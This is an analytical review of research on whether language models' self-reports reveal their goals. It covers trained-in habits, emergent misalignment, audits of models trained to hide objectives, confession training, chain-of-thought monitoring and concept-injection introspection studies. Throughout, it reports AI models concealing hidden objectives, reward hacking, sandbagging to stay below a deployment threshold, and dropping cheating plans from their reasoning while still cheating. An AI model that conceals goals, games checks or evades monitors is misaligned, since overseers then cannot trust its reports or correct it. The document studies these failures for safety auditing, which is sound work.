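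Even when a model doesn't suspect a test, its behaviour in one situation can be a poor guide to its behaviour in another. Blandfort and Pawar used software to write new scenarios from the same descriptions they had used for the self-reports. The models' rates of behaviour in these scenarios had an average correlation of only +0.14 with the rates in the original evaluations. The correlation was much higher for the blackmail, leaking and life-or-death scenarios (+0.56), but it fell to +0.27 when the software could see the original scenarios. The software then copied their format, such as an inbox full of e-mails, but seldom recreated the pressure that had led models to misbehave. Researchers can get a firmer standard for judging self-reports by training a goal into a model themselves, so that they don't have to infer it from behaviour alone.

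## Experiments on models whose goal is known because researchers trained it in

Because researchers know which goal they trained into a model, they can count how often it admits to that goal when asked, and how often a similar model without the goal falsely claims to have it. The first rate divided by the second is the likelihood ratio of an admission. The earlier calculations relied on invented figures for this ratio. Most of the trained-in goals are habits, such as taking risks or flattering users, and some are too narrow to count as intentions in the sense used here.

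### Describing a habit that nobody described

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a habit, such as making risky choices or writing insecure code, but never on a description of it. The models could later describe the habit without any examples in the prompt. One that had learned to write insecure code wrote, "The code I write is insecure." The researchers called this ability behavioural self-awareness.

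In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of the tasks on models that anyone can download. One model learned to prefer gambles, such as a 50% chance of a large reward, to a smaller certain gain. Another learned to write code with security flaws. The third task was a game called Make Me Say, where the model tries to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word, "ring" or "spring", without using it.

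After training, the researchers asked questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and "How secure is the code you write?" For the game, they asked the model to pick its target word from a list of ten, or to name a film with the word in its title. Answers matched the training 100% of the time for risk and 82% for insecure code. In the game, they matched 72% of the time when the target was "ring" and 68% when it was "spring".

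These rates depend on how much the question reveals about the answer. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models with planted habits general questions, such as whether they had any unusual characteristics. Models of three sizes, up to 14 billion parameters, described their habits less than 10% of the time. The habits and models differed from those Bozoukov and colleagues tested, but recognizing "insecure" when the question offers it is plainly easier than thinking of it unprompted. Someone looking for an unknown goal wouldn't know which options to offer.

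Bozoukov and colleagues also found that they could replace the training with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the network's internal activity. A vector for insecure code made the model call its code insecure in about 76 to 87% of answers. A vector for risk-taking made it call its code insecure in only 18 to 22%, and the insecure-code vector made it claim to like risk in about 11%. The study gives no rates for untrained models, but if we use the rates from these mismatched vectors as rough false-admission rates, an admission has a likelihood ratio of about 4 for insecure code and 9 for risk.

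The success of such a simple change suggests that the model doesn't need to examine its own choices to describe them. Training may push the network towards a theme, such as risk, which then affects its choices and its self-description separately. The description would then be a useful sign of the habit, even though the habit doesn't cause it. I expect self-descriptions to be less accurate when a goal requires a plan and has no obvious one-word theme, and the lower rates for Make Me Say are consistent with that.

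### Emergent misalignment

In a second 2025 study, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the bad behaviour as broad but uneven. One explanation is the theory that training selects a character, since a character who would sabotage a user's code would probably do other harmful things too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about the cause. It also cites evidence that the training data affects the kind of misbehaviour. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tend to make harmful recommendations.

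The advantage of emergent misalignment here is that the model becomes broadly harmful without being shown examples of broad harmfulness. The harmfulness is a side effect of training, as an unintended goal would be.

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) tested whether emergently misaligned models can report how training has changed them. The researchers trained GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. They then retrained each model on the same questions with correct answers, or on coding tasks with secure solutions.

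At each stage, the researchers measured harmfulness with 320 provocative prompts, such as requests for insults or criminal advice. They also had the models choose between harmful and harmless options in hypothetical situations, and rate themselves. In one version of the self-rating, the model answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for a trait. The table gives averages over the three model sizes, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

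| Measure | After wrong trivia | After retraining | After insecure code | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Choice of harmful options | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Self-rated harmfulness | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The original models' answers averaged 0.07 for harmfulness. Across all fifteen models (original, harmful and retrained), self-rated harmfulness correlated with measured harmfulness at 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that asking a model about itself can usefully supplement testing it.

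The retrained trivia models are a reason for caution, because their self-ratings recovered much further than their behaviour. The full-sized model had nearly recovered, at 0.18, so the two smaller ones must have averaged about 0.56. Anyone who relied on their self-ratings would have thought the retraining had worked. Some of the gap between self-ratings and behaviour may come from the scoring, which counted only the most harmful of ten answers to each prompt. A model that gave nine harmless answers and one very harmful one would score badly, but could fairly describe itself as mostly harmless.

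Vaugrante and colleagues concede that the harmful training may have taught the models to call themselves harmful as one more learned behaviour. A model that has come to write as a villain will give harmful answers and may also boast about them, as villains in fiction often do. That self-description is still a sign that training changed the model. But a model that had come to write as a secretive villain would be just as harmful and would rate itself harmless.

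Some evidence suggests that emergent misalignment also makes models less honest. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to about 41%. The model's score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

### Models trained to hide what they do

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of a reward model, which scores answers during post-training, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then tested methods of finding this objective.

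Other researchers later built an open replica from Llama 3.3 70B, with 52 behaviours that served the same objective. When Shenoy and colleagues asked the replica 100 general questions, its answers disclosed two of the 52.

One method in Marks's audit has the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. The researcher does this by ending the prompt with the marker that opens the user's turn. Training against disclosure applies mainly to what the assistant says, so the model may reveal the concealed information when it writes as the user. A second method removes the chat template and has the model continue ordinary text.

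*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how well these methods work on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Some had learned the behaviour from 3,000 example conversations, and others from 40,000 invented documents describing it. The models often confessed when asked directly, so the researchers took the questions that had drawn confessions, rewrote the revealing parts of the answers, and trained the models again on the results. After that, the models seldom confessed but still showed the behaviours.

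An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. With ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations, partly because some models flattered the investigator or promoted themselves without being asked. Letting the investigator write its own prompts for user messages or raw text didn't help. When a helper model generated many varied prompts, the success rate rose to 53.2% with user messages and 58.0% with raw text. Supplying the opening words of the assistant's answer, as in the paperclip example, resulted in a 51.6% success rate.

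These results show that text can contain evidence of a goal the assistant denies having, but not that any particular piece of text is reliable. An investigation counted as a success even if nine of its ten guesses were wrong, and in a real audit nobody would know which guess was right.

Ordinary behaviour can also contradict a denial. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained models to believe that the user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asked one of these models to translate an account of a trip to the bakery into French, it used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". When asked whether the user was male or female, it replied that it had no information. One feminine ending might be chance, but the same choice in many translations would be good evidence of the hidden belief.

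Cooney and colleagues point out that models with planted secrets may not be lying when they deny them. A model can learn to answer "no" as a reflex, without believing that the answer is false. They reviewed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Whether a denial is a lie or a reflex makes little difference to someone reading it, since training produced it either way. The distinction matters when trying to correct the model, because training it to be honest can't make it report something it doesn't know.

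### Training models to admit goals and misconduct

If training can teach a model to conceal its goal, it may also be able to teach the model to disclose it. But researchers might reward confessions that only sound candid. The model could then learn to confess to whatever seems plausible, which would make its confessions as uninformative as trained denials.

A model can invent a detailed confession even without such a reward. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) trained models on the output of other models. One trained model, whose teacher had no planted quirk, invented a confession that was specific and sounded sinister. It repeatedly claimed goals involving user engagement and data collection, but the details depended largely on the question.

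*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) reports the best rates. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short dialogues in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer had been correct. The dialogues never mentioned hidden objectives. The researchers then gave the model longer tasks with an objective in its prompt, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more, and told it to keep the objective secret.

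Before the training, GPT-4.1 never admitted to the secret objective. Afterwards its F1 score, which both missed and false admissions lower, was 0.98 out of 1. When it had no secret objective, it falsely admitted to one 0 to 1% of the time. These figures imply that it missed roughly 3 or 4% of the real objectives, so it was about 100 or more times as likely to admit to a secret objective when it had one as when it didn't. It was less complete about the details, revealing between 28% and 100% of them depending on the task.

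Li and colleagues tested what the training had taught GPT-4.1 by using hard questions that it consistently got wrong. When they trained it to call its answers false, which was accurate but contradicted what it believed, it mostly stopped admitting to hidden objectives later. When they trained it to call those same answers true, as it believed, much of the effect returned. If the model had only learned to sound contrite, the first kind of training should have worked better, because it had the model admitting to mistakes. This is good evidence that the original training encouraged the model to report its beliefs.

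Li and colleagues put the hidden objective in the prompt, so the model only had to report what it had read. It admitted to the objective whether or not it had managed to carry it out. The trained model could also detect most of the objectives in records of tasks done by the original GPT-4.1. The training made the model generally less obedient to its developer's instructions, and its compliance fell from 72% to 61% when they conflicted with the user's. This probably made it more likely to reveal objectives it had been told to keep secret. Li and colleagues warn that their results might not apply to objectives that a model acquires in training.

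OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a different way to train a model to admit what it did wrong. After answering, a version of GPT-5 Thinking writes a separate report that lists the instructions it should have followed and states whether it followed them. A second model scores the report only for honesty, and nothing in the report affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats can therefore keep the reward for cheating and get another for admitting it.

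In tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it concealed depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be 8.8% if it did so in half of the cases, and 44% if it did so in a tenth of them. OpenAI gives no average for false confessions in the announcement, and attributes most errors to genuine confusion.

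OpenAI used a weak judge to test whether the model would learn to fool it. The model had to write sentences alternating between exactly 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, which tricked the judge into accepting them. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, and eventually the model confessed to nearly all of its violations.

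Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, suggest that the model reported its failures accurately because a true confession is easier to write and check than an elaborate lie. For example, once the model points out a sentence with the wrong number of words, even a poor judge can verify the mistake. The model's reports were also accurate when it had followed its instructions, so it hadn't simply learned to confess every time.

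This argument is weaker for goals, because a judge can't verify a motive by counting words. In one of Barak and colleagues' tests, the model had read that it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50%. It often admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it did so to stay below the threshold. Confession training had made it less likely to confess fully on this test, though it helped on most others. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer questions honestly and still not mention what nobody thought to ask about.

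Shenoy and colleagues tried to remove the need for specific questions. They planted known habits in hundreds of copies of a model, then trained an "introspection adapter", a small addition to the network that makes each copy describe its own habit. They also rewarded accurate descriptions over invented ones. With the adapter attached, the replica of Marks's model disclosed 16 of its 52 behaviours instead of two. But its descriptions never mentioned the objective behind all of them, which was to get high scores from the reward model.

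The adapter also produced many false admissions. It reported some kind of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in 33.0% of answers from models that did sandbag and 15.8% of answers from models with other planted behaviours. Admissions were therefore only about twice as common in the sandbagging models. The adapter's reports also depended on which behaviours it had been trained on. In one test on models with harmful behaviours, adding harmless behaviours to its training cut the rate of correct reports from 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because it had learned to expect harmless ones.

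### Goals that nobody planted

A planted goal may be easier for a model to state than one that forms in ordinary training. The clearest evidence comes from Sheshadri and colleagues, who planted behaviours in some models by training them on documents describing the behaviour, and in others by training them only on examples of it. The models trained on documents confessed more readily, even after training against confession. Having models continue raw text exposed the behaviour in over 80% of investigations of the document-trained models. It helped much less with the models trained on examples, and the benefit largely disappeared when the researchers used their stronger method of training against confession.

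The documents had taught the model the habit and also described it. A developer who rewards a model for pleasing users doesn't also give it thousands of reports saying that it wants to please them, so a goal formed this way is probably more like the habits learned from examples. The comparison isn't perfect, though, because the internet contains plenty of text saying that AI assistants flatter people.

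A goal may also be harder to report if the model has had it from the start. Shenoy and colleagues usually trained an adapter on a normal model and then looked for a habit planted afterwards. For two habits, they also tried planting the habit first and training the adapter on the resulting model. With the adapter, the models then reported the habits in 8 to 10% of answers, compared with 22 to 26% when the habits were planted afterwards. Even 8% is encouraging, because the adapter was never trained to report these habits and the models never reported them without it. But an unintended goal from a developer's own training would also be in the model before the adapter was trained, which is the harder case.

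In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied 213 published models that other people had adapted for various purposes, so nobody had planted the changes for the experiment. Using 1,523 test prompts, they measured whether each model had become more or less willing to help with harmful requests, such as writing a phishing email, than the model it was adapted from. They then trained adapters to describe these changes. The adapters also worked to some extent on new models and on kinds of harm that weren't covered in their training.

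This shows that researchers can train models to report some side effects of training, as well as planted habits. But a greater willingness to help with phishing isn't a goal of the model's own, and Yoshida and colleagues had to measure the side effects first to know which reports to reward. Researchers would have no such measurements for an unknown goal in an ordinary assistant. When Shenoy and colleagues attached their adapter to the original Llama model, in which they had planted nothing, many of the behaviours it reported were ones the adapter had learned to describe in other models.

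## Studies of written reasoning and internal states

A model's confession, whether or not it was trained to confess, is an answer to a question. Researchers can also examine the written reasoning (chain of thought) and the activity inside the network that come before the answer. Both are closer to whatever produces the model's behaviour, so they might show a goal that the final answer leaves out.

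### Why written reasoning might be better evidence

A language model performs a fixed amount of calculation for each word fragment it produces. Hard problems take more, so the model writes intermediate results into its context and builds on them. It probably has to write down a long plan at some point in this text, but it can leave the plan out of its final answer.

Training may also distort the reasoning less than it distorts the answers. Some developers hide the written reasoning from the graders that set rewards, so training does not directly reward reasoning that sounds good. This protection is incomplete because the same network writes both the reasoning and the answers, and habits it learns in one can spread to the other.

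Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, tested the effect of penalizing a model for reasoning about cheating. The model could cheat on programming tasks by getting the tests to pass without solving the problem, and its reasoning often included a plan to do so. Under a heavy penalty, the model kept cheating but the plan mostly disappeared from its reasoning, so anyone relying on the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the penalty had worked.

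### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Even without that kind of penalty, a model's reasoning can omit what led to its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one option. The hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favoured the option, or a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had presumably caused the switch, and a complete account of the model's reasoning would mention it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 mentioned it in 39%.

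Chen and colleagues also trained a model in settings where a similar hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The model learned to give the rewarded answer in over 99% of cases. In five of the six settings, its reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

Silence about a hint is therefore only weak evidence that the model didn't use it. Suppose a model never claims to have used a hint that it didn't use. If it mentions the hints it did use 25% of the time, as Claude did, silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.75 for the hypothesis that the hint affected the answer, which lowers a 50% suspicion only to 43%. A mention of the hint is much stronger evidence that the hint affected the answer, since there would be little reason to mention it otherwise.

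These results apply only partly to goals. A hint influences a single answer and isn't something the model pursues. The model can also use a hint without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about it. A model that had to deceive several people over a long task would have more need for notes, so its reasoning might reveal more than Chen and colleagues' figures suggest.

Even when a model's reasoning states a goal, we have to ask where the statement came from. Researchers wrote the opening words of Claude Opus 4's paperclip plan, and they gave GPT-4 the task that led it to deceive the TaskRabbit worker.

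### Monitorability

A model's written reasoning might leave out half of what influenced its answer and still be useful to a supervisor because it reveals every attempt to cheat. Researchers call reasoning monitorable if a reader, often another model, can use it to tell something important about the model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model at the time. Monitorability can fall without a model learning to hide anything, because a more capable model may be able to do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which would leave less for a supervisor to read. Either way, written reasoning that shows no sign of a bad motive becomes weaker evidence that the model has none.

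In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, used agents' written reasoning to judge their motives after a security incident. If the models' reasoning were harder to monitor, investigators would have to rely more on what the agents did, but the same action can serve several goals.

### Adding a concept to a network's activity

Researchers can also study a model's internal activity. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Some patterns in these numbers correspond to recognizable concepts. In concept injection, researchers add such a pattern to the model's activity and ask the model whether anything unusual is happening. Because they added the pattern themselves, they know the correct answer.

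Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used this method on Anthropic's Claude models. To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", he recorded the network's activity after the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activity for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

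Lindsey set four requirements for counting a report as introspective. Three of them are that the report is accurate, that it depends on the internal state it describes (the causation condition again), and that this dependence runs through the network's internal activity. The last of these excludes reports that a model could infer from its own text, such as concluding that something had happened because it kept writing about dust.

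Lindsey's last requirement, that the model represent the fact about its own state before stating it, is the hardest to test. If researchers inject the pattern for "love" and ask a model what it is thinking about, it might begin "I am thinking about", as the question invites, and then produce "love" only because the injection made that word likely. Lindsey therefore asked whether the model detected an injected thought, and counted a success only if it said so before mentioning the concept. He considers this indirect evidence and doesn't claim to have found the representation itself.

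Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 correctly reported the injection about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The true false-alarm rate is therefore probably below 3%, which gives a reported injection a likelihood ratio of at least about 7. A denial is much weaker evidence, with a ratio of about 0.8, because the models usually missed the injection.

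In one odd failure, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model responded, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injection had plainly affected the text, though the model denied detecting it. Stronger injections made the models write about the concept without recognizing it as unusual, and still stronger ones produced nonsense.

The explanation in the prompt mattered a great deal. When Lindsey left it out and asked Claude Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the model said yes in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% without one, a likelihood ratio of about 2. Only two of the 50 answers with an injection suggested that the model had identified the concept. Someone looking for an unknown goal would be in much the same position, with no description of what to look for.

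When Claude correctly named an injected concept, such as "poetry", it often added details that the experiment couldn't check, describing the thought as a whisper or a sudden awareness. Lindsey warns that such details may be invented, and naming the concept correctly doesn't show that they are true.

### Words that the model disowns or accepts

Another of Lindsey's experiments addresses intention more directly. He inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as if Claude Opus 4.1 had written it, and asked about it in the next turn. Claude called it an accident. He then repeated the conversation but added the pattern for "bread" to the network's activity before the inserted word, and Claude accepted the word as intentional.

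Claude's answer therefore depended on the earlier activity, not just on whether "bread" fitted the conversation. This is some evidence that a model can use a record of what it was about to write when it says what it meant to write. But the record can mislead the model, as it did when Claude claimed to have intended a word that Lindsey had inserted.

Intending to write a word is also very different from having a goal that lasts across situations. A model could accurately track the next few words it intends to write and still be wrong about why it keeps recommending one manufacturer. Lindsey found that the ability to track intended words was most sensitive to a different layer than the ability to detect injected thoughts, so success at one kind of self-report may be weak evidence of success at another.

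### Attempts to repeat the result

Few outsiders can alter Claude's internal activity, so they have mostly tested models whose weights are public. *Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post, reports that injecting thoughts into such models also raised the probability of "yes" on unrelated questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" When a model answers "yes" to the question about injected thoughts, the injection may therefore only have made "yes" more likely. Lindsey had tried unrelated questions on Claude Opus 4.1 and found no increase in affirmative answers, so the objection is stronger for the open models than for his main result.

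Size alone doesn't seem to produce the ability. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports that a search across injection strengths and layers in one of the largest open models found no response that met Lindsey's strict criteria. When the injection was strong enough for the model to name the concept reliably, the surrounding text was nonsense. The post also discusses "causal bypassing", a problem Morris and Plunkett raised in 2025. An intervention might produce an accurate report without going through the state the report describes, as in the example of "love".

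A reader's comment on *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* proposes a test that avoids models' bias towards answering "yes". The researcher injects a concept into one of five sentences and asks the model which one. Guessing would be right a fifth of the time. The commenter found that larger models did better and concluded that a correct answer must involve real access to internal states. That conclusion seems too strong to me, since the injection may just make one sentence more prominent, and a model could pick it for that reason without representing anything about its own state.

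Open models may also have some introspective ability that their answers don't show. In *Latent Introspection*, Kulveit and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model denied the injection in its answers, but the researchers found clear signs of detection when they converted the activity of intermediate layers into word probabilities. These signs weakened in the final layers. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection in AI might work raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The small rise in false alarms suggests that the improvement didn't come from a general bias towards answering "yes".

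Its answers also carried some information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. The better prompt raised the amount from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. If all nine concepts were equally common, perfect identification would give log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, so the model was still far from naming them reliably.

Macar, Yang and colleagues found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) that detection was strongest when a post-trained model answered as an assistant. They conclude that post-training largely brings out the ability. Lindsey found that none of the base models he tested made correct detections at a higher rate than false alarms. Post-training may therefore help a model report some of its inner states, even though it also teaches the model to deny having them.

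In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of this research and repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models. He also examined how much assistants' trained denials of mental states affected the results, and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. He calls the results "fairly messy" and thinks other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection.

Shiller doesn't reach a definite verdict, because the most promising models belong to companies that don't let outsiders alter the models' internal activity. He argues that researchers with access now need to show that those models differ from the open ones. This is reasonable, because although Lindsey's tests rule out several simple explanations in Claude's case, independent researchers haven't been able to test the alternatives on the same models.

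### A state that changes behaviour but not reports

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, studied a pattern that affected models' choices, whereas the injected "bread" pattern has no obvious importance to what a model does. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had identified the pattern Ferrara studied by comparing models' activity for descriptions of pain with their activity for similar descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. They called it a pain direction, but neither the name nor the experiments establish that the models felt anything.

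Ferrara tested a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and two Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion. He added the pattern to each model's activity while it worked on neutral tasks, then asked it whether anything had changed. The possible answers were pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing. A model might guess what had happened by reading its own gloomy answer, so in a control condition he showed the model the same altered text without adding the pattern.

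The models hardly ever named pain. The largest model never named it in 2,880 trials, including trials with a version that researchers had trained not to deny having feelings. The smaller models named it in 4 of 120 trials under one combination of wording and strength, and in 3 of 120 from the text alone.

The choice of label may partly explain this. When Ferrara had Llama complete neutral prompts under the pain pattern, it often wrote words such as "guilty" and "ashamed" but never words for physical pain. Offering "pain" as an answer may have been a poor way to ask about the state. But even if the label was wrong, the models should still have answered that something had changed, and they usually answered that nothing had.

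The networks still contained the information. A simple classifier applied to their activity just before the report distinguished pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy. Ferrara also trained adapters that let the models report the state correctly on every new task.

The pattern also changed what the models chose to do. In one test, the largest model could turn on a desk lamp or delete a user's photographs. It deleted the photographs in 80 to 83% of trials with the pain pattern and 16 to 29% with a sadness pattern. These results show that the pattern could affect behaviour without any sign of it in the model's reports. But the order in which Ferrara described the options had a large effect in a related test, so the choices don't show a settled wish to destroy photographs.

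Ferrara tested whether the models couldn't report the state because he had removed the pattern before asking. He kept it active during the question and the answer. At the strength that had changed the models' choices in the earlier work, they named pain in at most 1.9% of trials. At a higher strength, Llama named pain in 37.8% of reports about itself, but also in 38.3% of its judgements of a neutral passage by somebody else. The pattern had affected how it described emotions in general, so the higher rate isn't good evidence of introspection.

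Ferrara trained the adapters to report some injected states and then tested them on others. Llama named none of the new states, and Qwen named at most 6% of them under the wording used in training. Qwen reported sadness as pain every time, apparently because pain was the closest state it had learned to name. If a model were trained to report planted goals and then asked about unknown ones, it could make the same mistake and confidently name a familiar goal instead.

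Training can improve detection of injected concepts in some cases. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites work by Rivera and Africa in which trained models detected up to 95.5% of injections and identified 71.2% of concepts that weren't in the training, with no false alarms. But Ferrara reports that this skill carried over only to concepts whose patterns were close to ones the models had learned. Nobody knows in advance how close an unintended goal will be to the goals researchers have planted.

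### Steering what a model says about itself

Researchers can also steer what a model says about itself, as Bozoukov and colleagues did with their vectors. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), Berg and colleagues asked models to focus continuously on their own processing and then describe it. Under these instructions, the models often claimed to have experiences.

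Berg and colleagues adjusted internal features associated with deception and role play in Llama 3.3 70B. When they suppressed these features, the model claimed to have experiences in 96% of trials, compared with 16% when they strengthened them. If the model were only playing a conscious character, we might expect it to stop making these claims when researchers suppressed role play. Suppressing the features also made its answers to ordinary factual questions more truthful.

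However, the adjustment may have changed only how the model speaks. An assistant's usual denial of experience is part of a character, so weakening features for playing characters might remove the denial and leave more of the human voice in the training data. Maczan found that claims to experience became more common when he just removed the chat template. Better answers to factual questions also don't show that the model's claims about experience are true.

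A 2026 study by Kim and colleagues gives more reason for caution. According to Live Science's *If AI thinks it's conscious, it's more likely to believe in vampires*, the researchers steered models towards or away from claiming to be conscious and gave them standard psychological and sociological surveys. Steering them towards it also made them more likely to express belief in vampires, karma and ghosts.

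The intervention presumably gave the models no new information about vampires. It may have made them more likely to attribute minds to things, or to agree with a range of strange statements. In either case, the claim to be conscious was part of a wider change in what the models said, so we can't treat it as a reading of one internal state.

The same objection would apply to a pattern that made a model say it wanted freedom. If strengthening the pattern also made the model say that dogs and thermostats wanted freedom, the pattern would be unlikely to represent the model's own goal.

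### Linking a report to a goal

A statement about a goal passes Šekrst's test only if it changes when researchers change the goal's internal representation. The model's behavior must change too, or the representation isn't a goal in the working sense. The pain pattern in Ferrara's study changed the model's behavior but not its reports. Berg and colleagues changed a model's reports, but that alone can't show that the model has a different goal.

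The shopping assistant discussed earlier says it favours no brand but keeps recommending one manufacturer. Researchers might find a pattern in its network that seems to represent favouring that manufacturer. If the recommendations even out when they weaken the pattern, the pattern probably contributes to the behaviour. If the assistant gives the same denial whether the pattern is strong or weak, the denial doesn't depend on the preference. The assistant's statements would be much better evidence about its preference if it admitted to the preference when the pattern was strong and stopped admitting to it when the pattern was weak.

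Even then, the pattern might only make the manufacturer's name more likely in any text. Both the recommendations and the admission would change, although neither reflected a preference. Bozoukov and colleagues' steering vectors raise a similar problem.

Researchers could adapt Ferrara's comparison with somebody else's passage by asking the model which brand another shop's assistant favours. If strengthening the pattern makes the model name the same manufacturer there too, its statement about itself is weak evidence of its intentions. Researchers could also replace the pattern with one for a different manufacturer and see whether the admission and the recommendations both switch to that manufacturer, while answers about geography or cooking stay the same.

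Finding the right pattern is harder. Ferrara could train his classifier because he knew which state he had added in every trial. Researchers looking for an unknown goal have no such labels, and they may find a pattern that represents someone else's goal, such as David's ambition, which the model didn't share. When Lindsey told models not to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence, the pattern for aquariums was still stronger than usual, though weaker than when he told them to think about aquariums. Researchers would therefore have to check whether a pattern still guides what the model does when the prompt is unrelated to it.
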